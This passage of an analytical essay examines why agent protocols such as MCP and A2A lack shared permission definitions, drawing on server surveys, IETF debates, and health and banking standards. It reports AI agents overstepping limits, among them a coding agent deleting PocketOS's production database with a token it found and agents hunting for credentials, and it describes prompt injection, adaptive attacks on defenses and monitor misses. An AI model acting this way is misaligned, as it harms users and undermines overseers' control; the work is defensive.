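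Yet they conclude that agents need more standardization. If only the owner knows what its permissions allow, it needs a common way to tell the agent. In their example, an airline customer wants to let an agent change reservations but not delete them. The agent can ask for the right scope only if the airline has published a description of its scopes and the operations each one allows. The argument therefore supports letting the airline write the definitions, but not leaving the agent unable to read them.

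Rosenberg and Jennings identify a harder problem when one agent hands work to another. An agent can take on tasks that nobody listed in advance, so it's unclear how a user could limit it with a list of permitted operations. They write only that this "would need to be sorted out". This problem is a better reason for caution than the owner's special knowledge, because even an owner who wanted to publish every definition would face it.

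### One thousand connectors or seventy

One argument for a common message format is that it reduces the number of connectors developers have to build. Suppose 20 AI applications each need to use 50 services. Without a common protocol, every pair needs its own connector, for a total of 20 × 50 = 1,000. If each application and service implements a shared protocol once, developers need only 20 + 50 = 70 implementations, 93% fewer.

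A shared permission vocabulary usually saves less, because the services do different things. Suppose each service has ten actions that require permission. Without shared definitions, each application has to handle 500 of them, or 10,000 for all 20 applications. Now let v be the number of actions, out of ten, that are the same at every service. Each application and each service can implement those once, and the rest still need separate work for every pair:

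**Work = 70v + 1,000(10 − v)**

| The 50 services | Shared actions (v) | Definitions to implement | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated services with nothing in common | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Mixed services that all let users read, change and delete records | 3 | 7,210 | 28% |
| Banks that all offer the same ten actions | 10 | 700 | 93% |

The model is crude because it counts every definition as equal work and leaves out the time a committee needs to agree on one. A language model might also learn some definitions from each service's documentation, which would make separate definitions less work but also less dependable. Still, the crude model fits the history of WebDAV's permissions, which survived in calendar software, where programs do much the same things, but were little used in general file sharing.

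The arithmetic also weights all actions equally, although a shared definition of "send money" could prevent more harm than twenty definitions for sorting and renaming files. Some parts of a permission don't depend on the service. An expiry time, a one-use limit and a command to cancel can mean the same thing at a bank and a photo site. For each of these, a standard would replace 1,000 separate arrangements with 70 implementations, as it does for messages.

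### Why connection comes before security

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) examined eight case studies for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical direction. They concluded that a new protocol mainly has to meet a real need and benefit early adopters before everyone else joins. Good design and security made little difference at first, partly because attackers tend to ignore a protocol until many people use it.

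HTTP spread while it still sent passwords in readable form. WEP, an early security scheme for Wi-Fi, had serious flaws but became popular because there was no alternative. Later success depended on whether engineers could repair the flaws. The Wi-Fi standard left room to replace WEP, while some early online games failed because they couldn't stop cheating. MCP has followed a similar path so far, launching without authorization rules and adding them four months later.

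SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely, shows that security can also help a protocol spread. Users installed it because it directly protected them. It was also easy to set up because it accepted an unfamiliar computer's key on the first connection, which users liked although experts criticized it.

Companies have less incentive to support detailed payment permissions. The bank has to define and enforce them, and the assistant's developer has to write software that requests them, but much of the benefit goes to the user. Neither company gains much until the other has done its part. Thaler and Aboba describe a similar problem with multicast, a method of sending one stream to many receivers. It never succeeded across the wider internet, where every router along the way had to support it but applications received most of the benefit.

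Harm can also fall on people who had no say in the design. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. A later paper, *Information Security Economics*, reports that Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution in 2000 because the owner doesn't pay the full cost. The same paper cites the economist Hal Varian on viruses that used home computers to attack large companies' websites. He observed that a consumer might pay 20 dollars to protect her own hard disk but would be less willing to pay it to protect a wealthy corporation.

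The developer of the office assistant is in a similar position. A broad token makes the connection more likely to work the first time, which wins users. If the agent later sends 4,800 euros to a stranger, the user or the bank will probably bear most of the loss. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) includes the remark that it can be rational for a software company to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

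None of these works studied agent protocols, and MCP's maintainers have not always put convenience first. The July 2026 revision requires clients to check which authorization server sent a reply, which adds work for developers without making connecting easier. But this rule, like most of MCP's strict ones, controls where credentials go without limiting what they permit.

Permission management is also a business for companies such as Okta and WorkOS, which could lose customers more easily if those customers could move their rules to a competitor. Clark and colleagues describe a similar conflict over internet addresses, where customers had to renumber their computers to change providers. The market for agents' permissions is still open. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) finds that messaging and tool access have largely converged on A2A and MCP, while identity and delegation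 have many competing approaches and no clear winner. The most downloaded identity project, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identifies the agent making a request but not whom it acts for or what that person authorized. Edwards has a commercial interest in the question because he runs two companies in this field.

There is little evidence that vendors have blocked a shared vocabulary for permissions. Okta supports MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which standardizes how an access decision reaches a server but not the rules behind it. This suits Okta because it sells software for managing those rules, but it also follows the principle of separating policy from mechanism, so Okta's motive can't be inferred from its support.

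### The agentproto session in Vienna

On 23 July 2026, the IETF held a session in Vienna to consider starting a working group on agent communication, called agentproto. The group would define how agents maintain a session with one another and write a framework showing how other standards fit together. The chairs' slides, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), left authorization to the OAuth group, agent identity to the WIMSE group, and MCP and A2A to the Linux Foundation. The slides said of all this work, "We can reference and coordinate with this work — we cannot direct it".

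The draft charter called for tokens whose scopes apply to specific operations and for privileges that can change with the context, but it expected the OAuth group to develop any necessary changes to OAuth. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proponents, told the session that he also expected the OAuth group to work out how to describe what an agent may do, according to draft minutes from the IETF (2026).

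For the 480-euro invoice, MCP relies on OAuth for authorization, A2A leaves it to whichever system the server has chosen, and agentproto would also use OAuth. OAuth, in turn, leaves the meaning of each scope to the service. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but no group is responsible for defining what permission to pay an invoice includes.

Participants supported forming a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected its initial scope by 124 to 38. Critics of the charter wanted different things, so the second vote doesn't show that participants opposed standard permissions. Stephen Farrell wanted a smaller scope, arguing that the authorization information agents would pass around is very complicated and that nobody has demonstrated a safe way to handle it. He suggested waiting for a proof of concept. Pamela Dingle suggested discussing revocation, which is much harder than starting a session.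 Justin Richer warned that attenuation across boundaries often involves expanding rights within a limited scope, much like Hydra's exception for trusted procedures.

Farrell's objection is the best technical reason for delay. Prakash's tests of delegation tokens don't resolve it, because they ran on one computer rather than between several companies, each with its own agents and rules.

The session also raised doubts about adoption. 137 people offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage sessions at scale, would rebuild their work on a new IETF layer. A participant from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which was some sign of cooperation.

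Other groups are working on the same problems. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a March 2026 session meant to summarize related work at the Linux Foundation, the web standards body W3C and the mobile network body 3GPP. In Vienna, two other agent proposals made less progress than agentproto. Forkast reports that the IETF deferred one and the other ended quietly. The organizers of agentproto expected to coordinate with outside projects through people who take part in both, according to their session request, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*.

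Neither slowness nor divided responsibility fully explains why standards bodies leave permissions out. Slowness is a common complaint, and Grace Rachmany asked in Vienna how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. A side meeting in Montreal in November 2025 drew 125 people in the room and about as many online, according to the IETF blog post that listed permissions among the open questions. Eight months later, participants were still debating the charter. But slowness explains little about MCP, whose maintainers changed its authorization rules four times in 16 months without defining what any scope permits. Divided responsibility doesn't explain the gap in USB, whose developers controlled both the device classes and the certificate system and still left policy to each host.

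Patents can also obstruct a standard, as they did when the MARID group tried to agree on email authentication. Thaler and Aboba observe that companies often choose a technology without known patents even if it is technically worse. WAP, an early system for using the web on phones, required royalties on two patents and charged $27,000 to take part in its development. But the Vienna minutes record no patent objections, so they provide no evidence that patents are holding back agent permissions.

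The minutes include some discussion of legal responsibility. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would help establish who is liable for an agent, and said the American Bar Association was interested. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that an audit is useful only if someone can still identify who was responsible after sessions end and credentials expire. A bank might plausibly prefer its own definition of a payment permission because a shared one could affect who has to refund a mistake, but nobody in the minutes made this argument.

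### How to test the explanations

The design arguments justify letting services define their unusual actions and letting users, employers and banks set their own limits. Farrell's objection justifies waiting for a working demonstration, as long as someone is building one. Incentives and divided responsibility may explain why there are also no common rules for expiry, attenuation and revocation, but they don't justify leaving those rules out.

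How much weight each explanation deserves is partly an empirical question:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Services differ too much | Real tools have few actions in common | Most tools that send money, delete data or share it offer nearly the same actions |
| The harm falls on others | Services narrow their permissions after a law makes them refund losses | Permissions stay just as broad after such a law |
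| No group is responsible | A joint group with authority over messages and tokens agrees on common rules | Such a group still leaves them out |
| The technology is unproven | Trials between companies let authority grow or fail to revoke it | Trials succeed, but the standards don't change |

The first row would be the easiest to test, because MCP servers publish lists of their tools. Researchers could collect the lists from a few hundred servers, group the actions that do the same thing, and estimate v for different kinds of service. If v were high for payments and low for everything else, a payment vocabulary would be worth the effort, but a universal one probably wouldn't.

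A trial could test several explanations at once. Suppose a foundation published free software for a single-use permission that names a payee, a maximum amount and an expiry time, then offered it to banks and developers of assistants. If they adopted it and their products worked together, the main obstacle was probably that nobody had been responsible for writing it. If each bank added so many private fields that assistants again needed separate instructions for each bank, the services probably differ too much for one standard to cover. If banks ignored it even though customers asked for it and the software cost them little, incentives would be the more likely cause. The choice of banks would affect the result, since a bank that already has to refund unauthorized payments has more reason to take part.

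## What the gap does to agent safety

An overly broad permission does harm only when an agent makes a mistake or follows someone else's instructions. The permission then determines how much damage the agent can do. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that weak and overly broad credentials are common and that restricting agents' actions reduces successful attacks. But most of the documented failures happened because people did not use existing controls.

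### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it a license to write any file in that directory. Users could name a file where the compiler should put debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had a license to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

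The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare added the license, so Hardy doesn't blame it. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the license, but no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred capabilities, the kind of reference that Hydra used, because a capability identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply one for the debugging file and could not have supplied one for the billing file.

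The office assistant becomes a confused deputy if it obeys an instruction injected into the supplier's PDF and uses the user's `payments:write` token to pay, instead of the supplier, an account the attacker chose.

A language model is harder to protect than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler's own code distinguished its statistics from the user's output, though it had no way to pass that distinction to the operating system. The assistant receives both the user's request and the PDF as text, and *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't tell from text alone whether an adversary wrote it. A command for choosing between two authorities would help little, because the injected text might cause the model to choose the wrong one.

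Capabilities are a better fit, because the attacker could supply another account number but not the authority to pay it. This works only if the account number in the permission comes from a source the attacker can't change, such as the user's list of saved suppliers.

### Surveys of MCP servers

The largest survey of live servers came out in May 2026. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. The researchers, from Fudan University and Central South University in China, collected 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and confirmed 7,973 live servers:

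| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static token or key typically works until someone replaces it. Most of the servers without authentication that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

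Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, reports a higher figure in *Exposed by Design*. Padilla found 640 servers through eleven sources in July 2026 and tested 414 of them, of which 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. This figure overstates the problem because Padilla excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, and because the 380 include servers that required a static token or key. The one scan that separately counted servers offering tools without requiring any credential found 106 out of 464 (23%).

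Of the 464 servers in that scan, 193 had disappeared three days later. A count that gives equal weight to a weekend experiment and a bank's server is a poor measure of how many important services are exposed. Even so, Padilla found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without any access controls, and someone could misuse such a tool even if the server were online only briefly.

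Neither survey measured how much a valid token allowed its holder to do. Zhou and colleagues came closest when they tested 119 OAuth servers in detail. They found at least one flaw in every server and 325 in total, but all nine types of flaw concerned how a client obtains a token. The sample was also selective, because the researchers could only test servers that supported automatic client registration and let outsiders complete the login.

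Some of these flaws came from servers breaking existing rules. For example, some servers accepted a one-time code twice, and others didn't enforce PKCE, the protection against stolen codes that MCP requires. The registration flaws, which affected 96.6% of the 119 servers, are partly due to MCP's design. MCP had recommended automatic registration, which its maintainers are now phasing out. Some servers let an anonymous stranger register an application that would send users' codes to the stranger's address.

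Evidence about the credentials agents use is mostly anecdotal. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that members had seen companies store tokens that last four months for agents to use. It also reports that private equity firms had let AI assistants log in to email and document systems with partners' own credentials, which allows the assistants to do whatever the partners can do there. The foundation doesn't estimate how common either practice is.

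### Two incidents with broad permissions

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of the company's customers can't operate without the software.

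Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The agent was working on an unrelated problem, decided that a deletion would help, found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and sent the command. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the API the agent used carried it out immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

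Abdelwahab writes that a suitable narrower scope existed but Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, disputes how much a narrower scope would have helped. PocketOS had wanted a token for changing domain settings, but even Railway's narrowest API token could do anything within one environment, including deleting its storage. So a careful developer could have protected the company's other projects but not this database.

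The agent sent its command straight to Railway's interface, without using an agent protocol. Railway also has an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but this safer option doesn't protect anyone if an agent can find a more powerful token in a file.

The other incident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarizes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role of the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

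If Amazon is right, a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. That makes the incident weak evidence about AI but reasonable evidence about excess permission. Amazon responded partly by requiring a second person to review access to production systems.

The failures so far have different causes, and a better standard would not have prevented all of them:

| Failure | Was there already a remedy? |
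|---|---|
| Customer database open to anyone | Yes, MCP's OAuth procedure, which is optional |
| Servers that accept a one-time code twice | Yes, OAuth already forbids it |
| Servers that register any stranger's application | Partly; MCP now recommends another method |
| PocketOS deletion | Partly; narrower tokens existed, but the narrowest could still delete the database |
| AWS interruption | Yes, a narrower role |
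| Assistant pays the wrong account with a valid `payments:write` token | Only if the bank has designed its own |

The last row describes the clearest failure of the standards, but it is the only hypothetical one. The documented cases show that excess permission makes mistakes more damaging. They provide much less evidence that a shared vocabulary for permissions would have prevented these incidents, since a developer who ignores Railway's project tokens might ignore a standard version too.

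### Experiments with narrower permissions

Controlled tests can separate the effect of permissions from the carelessness of whoever set them. The most common test simulates an office. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, with instructions injected into some of the material the agent reads. Researchers report the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal (the attack success rate) and the share of ordinary tasks it completes.

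Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. It compares every call with a list of rules about tool names and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. For the invoice, the rules might develop like this:

```
From the user's request:
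  allow search_mail    if sender = "billing@supplier.example"

After the agent reads the invoice:
  allow search_mail    if sender = "billing@supplier.example"
  allow send_payment   if payee = "Supplier, saved account"
                       and amount = 480.00
```

An SMT solver, a conventional program that can prove logical statements about such rules, compares each new list with the old one. If the new list allows nothing extra, it takes effect at once. This one adds a payment, so it needs approval. This check for attenuation can be automatic because both lists use the same rule language, unlike the scopes of two different services.

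Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second test from 70.3% to 3.9%, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the expansions on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed review. Most of the attacks that succeeded on the second test used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. The researchers doubted that a person could identify these tools without knowing which ones to trust.

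*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for depending on rules that are easy to get wrong, and warns that injected text could lead the system to loosen them. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it would not stop an assistant from giving the user a false summary of the invoice.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone. According to Shi and colleagues, this keeps untrusted data from changing those steps. A line in the supplier's PDF could not add a second payment, because the plan already contains only one. Shi and colleagues also say that developers have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL.

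Early tests of such defenses mostly used fixed attacks, which a defense can learn to recognize. Ma and colleagues used a language model to revise each attack over six rounds, based only on how often earlier versions had worked. They tested ten defenses. The attack figures below are for agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old:

| Defense | How it works | Success of revised attacks | Loss of ordinary task completion |
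|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.4% | |
| PIGuard | Removes text that looks like an injection | 28.0% | A quarter to a half, on every model |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules | 7.7% | Up to 7 percentage points |
| DRIFT | Limits calls to a plan, with a language model as judge | 6.4% | 18 points |
| ROPE | Accepts sensitive inputs only if they trace back to the user | At most 11% for any kind of task | Up to 7 points |
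| CaMeL | Keeps untrusted data from changing the plan | Most effective overall | The largest loss on four of five models |

PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack. The defenses that restrict actions held up much better because they don't need to recognize an injection. Four of the six researchers behind this test also designed ROPE, so other researchers need to confirm its good result.

Attacks also succeed more often when the user states the task less precisely. With no defense, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and 63.9% and 43.3% of the time for the two more specific kinds of request. Ma and colleagues put "pay the bill in this file" in the middle category, because the user names the action but the file supplies the payee and the amount.

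The 480-euro invoice belongs there too, so it is hard for any permission system to handle. ROPE would probably refuse an account number that appears only in the PDF. That would stop the fraud but also block an honest first payment to a new supplier unless the user confirmed the number. Progent could ask for approval, but its rule-writing model might already have copied the attacker's number into the rule.

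AgentDojo also has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in one bill-paying task, the injected text replaced the bill, so the agent could not have completed the task under any defense. This flaw makes defenses look worse at preserving useful work during an attack, but it doesn't affect the losses in the table, which come from runs without attacks.

None of these defenses required changes to MCP or OAuth. They run on the user's side and rely on tool calls having a name and separate inputs, which MCP already provides. Progent's rules would have much less to check in a free-text A2A message. The bank also can't see whether the assistant that sent a payment order was using one of these defenses, so they give it no assurance.

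### Why people approve almost everything

Several of these designs eventually ask a person for approval. In August 2026, the US standards institute NIST warned in *Back to the Future* that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". Once users approve by reflex, their approval no longer shows that they agreed. NIST compared consent fatigue to an attack on phone logins, in which a thief who has a password sends approval requests until the owner taps "yes".

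Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

The second post describes a more informative experiment, in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic monitor, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

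The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. Anthropic was also arguing for its monitor, which it was about to turn on by default. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were the same at the start.

People look more closely at some requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are often a matter of taste, so some of those rejections had nothing to do with safety. Still, the difference suggests that a bank would get more careful answers by asking once about "480 euros to this supplier" than by asking every time the assistant searches a mailbox or opens a file.

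Users who are given a more precise way to write permissions may still write broad ones. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for commands it could run without asking. Many of these rules allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A standard payment permission with a field for the maximum amount could end up just as broad if users, tired of prompts, set the maximum to a million euros.

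### Harm that valid permissions allow

Even a narrow permission can allow a harmful action. Suppose the bank issues a token for one payment of exactly 480 euros to the supplier's saved account. The assistant can still pay for goods that never arrived, or pay an invoice the user meant to dispute. Anthropic's internal log contains a similar case from software development. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused copies of code, and the agent moved to delete the copies on a shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the agent's credentials covered both.

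Some harm comes from combining actions that are acceptable separately. The user might reasonably let the assistant read bank statements and send email to suppliers. If the assistant emails the statements to a supplier, it reveals what the user pays that supplier's competitors. The bank sees a permitted read request and the mail provider sees a permitted message, so neither can detect the leak from its own token, however detailed. Software that tracks data between tools, as CaMeL and ROPE do, could block the message, but it has to run where both actions are visible, usually alongside the agent.

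An agent may also get around its permissions. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent might exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential. The independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Finding a credential takes much less skill than a break-in. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file, and Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error and began searching the computer for other tokens. Making tokens expire quickly and tying them to a particular program's key would make found tokens less useful, but it wouldn't help against a flaw in the server that checks them.

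### Sandboxes, monitors and better-trained models

These limits support the serious objection that developers would prevent more harm by improving the agent and its surroundings than by adding permissions to a protocol. The evidence for training is strong. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so there was almost nothing left for a permission system to prevent.

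Newer models do well on harder tests too. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each on several coding agents in July 2026. With Claude Code's permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. With the monitor on, none succeeded. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models it tested. PIGuard's results show how much adaptation can matter, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

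But resisting injection doesn't prevent every kind of mistake. Nobody had injected instructions into the PocketOS agent. Anthropic lists overeager behavior and honest mistakes as separate reasons why agents take dangerous actions. The OpenID Foundation argues that even a model that resists injection perfectly is a risk if it has excessive privileges. Permissions also add protection to well-trained models. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%, a drop of more than nine-tenths.

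Sandboxes limit damage whatever the cause, and NIST recommends them for agents that run on a user's own machine. Anthropic calls them safe but laborious to maintain, because each new ability needs its own settings and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Paying an invoice requires the network. A sandbox that contains a `payments:write` token and a connection to the bank could protect the user's files from the assistant, but not the user's money.

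Monitors are the closest substitute for better permissions, because they can judge an action in context. One inside Anthropic stopped an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full control of the account. Among user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose which mode to use, so the monitor may not account for the whole difference.

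In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the monitor missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as consent to overwrite the shared history. The monitor had to infer the limits of the user's permission from the conversation because no record stated them. If a permission named the action and its target, a monitor could compare it directly with what the agent was about to do.

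For a coding agent on its developer's own machine, the objection is probably right. The developer controls the model, the sandbox and the monitor, and can improve all three without anyone agreeing on a standard. The objection is weaker for the invoice, because the bank controls none of the three. It can't tell which model chose the payment or whether a monitor reviewed it. The bank receives a token and a payment order, and apart from its own rules, it can enforce only the limits in the token.

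## Fields in which permissions were standardized

Health care and banking both have permissions that mean nearly the same thing at every organization that supports them. In each field, companies had already agreed on how to describe their data, and a regulator pushed the main companies to support the permissions. Attempts to cover every field at once have standardized how software writes rules or requests a decision, but not what each action means.

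### Health record scopes with a grammar

The health standards body HL7 publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format that divides a patient's record into types such as `Immunization`, `MedicationRequest` and `Observation`. The last of these covers laboratory results, vital signs and similar findings. SMART on FHIR is an OAuth profile for apps that use this data, and it builds its scopes from the same types. HL7's *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities* includes scopes like these, with the second shortened:

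```
patient/Observation.rs
patient/Observation.rs?category=(code system)|laboratory
```

The first scope lets an app read (`r`) and search (`s`) one patient's observations. The second adds a filter that limits the app to laboratory results. Other letters stand for creating, updating and deleting. A scope can also start with `user`, for the records the current user may see, or `system`, for software that has its own access.

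OAuth carries these labels as ordinary strings, but any hospital's software can interpret them because FHIR defines what an observation is. It can often compare them too, since one set of letters either contains another or doesn't, and a filter can only narrow a scope:

**laboratory observations, `rs` ⊆ all observations, `rs` ⊆ all observations, `cruds`**

A hospital could check whether one of these three scopes is narrower than another without asking the server that issued them, but nobody can do that with two banks' versions of `payments`. Two different filters are harder to compare, because which one is narrower may depend on the records.

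The current US edition of these rules, US Core 8.0.1, requires 24 scopes for whole types and eight filtered ones. Standardized scopes can still cause problems. A filtered scope releases every matching record, even if the record also belongs to other categories. If a patient's questionnaire answer about alcohol counts as both a survey and social history, an app with permission only for surveys will receive it. HL7's list also writes the web address for the social history category differently from the one for laboratory results, apparently by mistake. Software that compares the strings exactly might not recognize the social history address.

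### What US certification added

SMART's guide leaves many of its capabilities optional, but the US government's health technology office, ONC, requires them in certified record systems (ONC, *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)*). Patients must be able to authorize access by data type, from immunizations alone to everything the rule covers.

Certification is voluntary for developers, but several government programs require their participants to use certified software. MITRE's *ONC Certification Program* reports that the "vast majority" of US record systems are certified and credits financial incentives. Such wide certification is strong evidence that systems can accept the scopes, but it doesn't show how many patients or apps use them.

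The vocabulary and the regulation also no longer match. ONC's *§170.315(g)(10) Standardized API for patient and population services* set the end of 2025 as the deadline for US Core 6.1.0, two major versions behind HL7's current one. The regulation names a "Clinical Test" category that US Core doesn't contain, so ONC suggests using the code for procedures.

The rule's main aim is to give patients' apps access, which sometimes conflicts with least privilege. Certified systems must be able to issue many apps a refresh token that lasts at least three months. Hospitals can set shorter periods, but ONC warns that making patients log in too often could count as information blocking. Patients must be able to refuse lasting access. HL7 notes that people often pick "select all" when a consent page offers it, so patients might not use the more detailed choices they have.

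SMART also has letters for changing and deleting records, but certification only requires a product to let outside apps read them. The most widely supported shared permissions therefore include nothing comparable to paying an invoice.

In *Comments on the HTI-5 Proposed Rule (RIN 0955-AA16)* (2026), SMART Health IT, the group that created SMART, writes that FHIR access often misses the "long tail" of a record that the standard types don't cover. The group worries that vendors could demand extra fees or contracts when an AI agent uses the same interface as its user. It also opposed a plan to cut usage reporting to one general count, which wouldn't show how many different apps connect. In another comment, SMART Health IT calls access on someone else's behalf, such as a parent reading a child's record, "notoriously complex", so a shared vocabulary evidently doesn't make delegation easy.

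### The invoice as a payment consent

UK Open Banking lets a bank's customers give other companies access to their accounts. The UK competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to adopt it. For reading accounts, it defines permission codes such as `ReadTransactionsDetail`. Each code covers a group of data, and a company that obtains the code gets all the data in that group. According to Open Banking's *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026), customer research found that grouping the permissions and adding a layer of description helped people understand what they were sharing.

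Even a shared permission code can change in meaning. Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Specification* added the fields for the payer's and payee's banks to `ReadTransactionsDetail` during the drafting of version 3.1. An app that requested the same code before and after the change would have received different data.

Payments work differently, because the customer approves one specific payment instead of a category. Paying the 480-euro invoice under this design would go roughly like this:

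1. The assistant's payment provider sends the bank a proposed payment with the amount, the supplier's account number and a reference. The bank stores it and returns a consent ID.
2. The bank shows the user the supplier and the 480 euros. The user logs in and approves.
3. The provider submits the payment order with the consent ID.
4. The bank compares the order with the stored consent, makes the payment and marks the consent as used.

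Because each consent works only once, the bank would refuse to pay the invoice a second time. Rich Authorization Requests has no rule for that case.

Under the EU's 2018 rules on strong customer authentication, a customer approving an online payment must see the amount and the payee, and the bank's authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The rules allow exceptions, including one for payees the customer has listed as trusted, which would suit an assistant that pays regular suppliers overnight.

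This doesn't help if the user approves a fraudulent account number from the PDF. But payment law partly settles who bears the loss. Banks in the EU generally have to refund payments the customer never authorized, so they have a financial reason to check each order against the customer's consent.

The regulator also controls who can take part. Anyone can write an MCP client, but only a licensed firm can start payments from other people's accounts, so the assistant's developer would need a license or a licensed partner.

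A payment consent can also include some of the account access an agent needs to prepare the payment. In the United Arab Emirates, according to Nebras' *Account Permissions in a Payment Consent*, it can include only three permissions for reading accounts: the list of accounts, the full account details and the current balance. An agent could use them to check that the account holds enough money, but not to read the user's transaction history.

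### Mandates for purchases by agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to shopping. It relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase of particular items, and a Payment Mandate authorizes payment for them. The merchant first signs a description of the purchase. Both mandates contain a hash of this description, so neither works for a different basket or price. The user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional software, because AP2's designers treat any language model in the chain as a potential attacker.

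Three parties then check different things, also with conventional software:

| Who checks | What they receive | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout Mandate | It matches the purchase the merchant signed |
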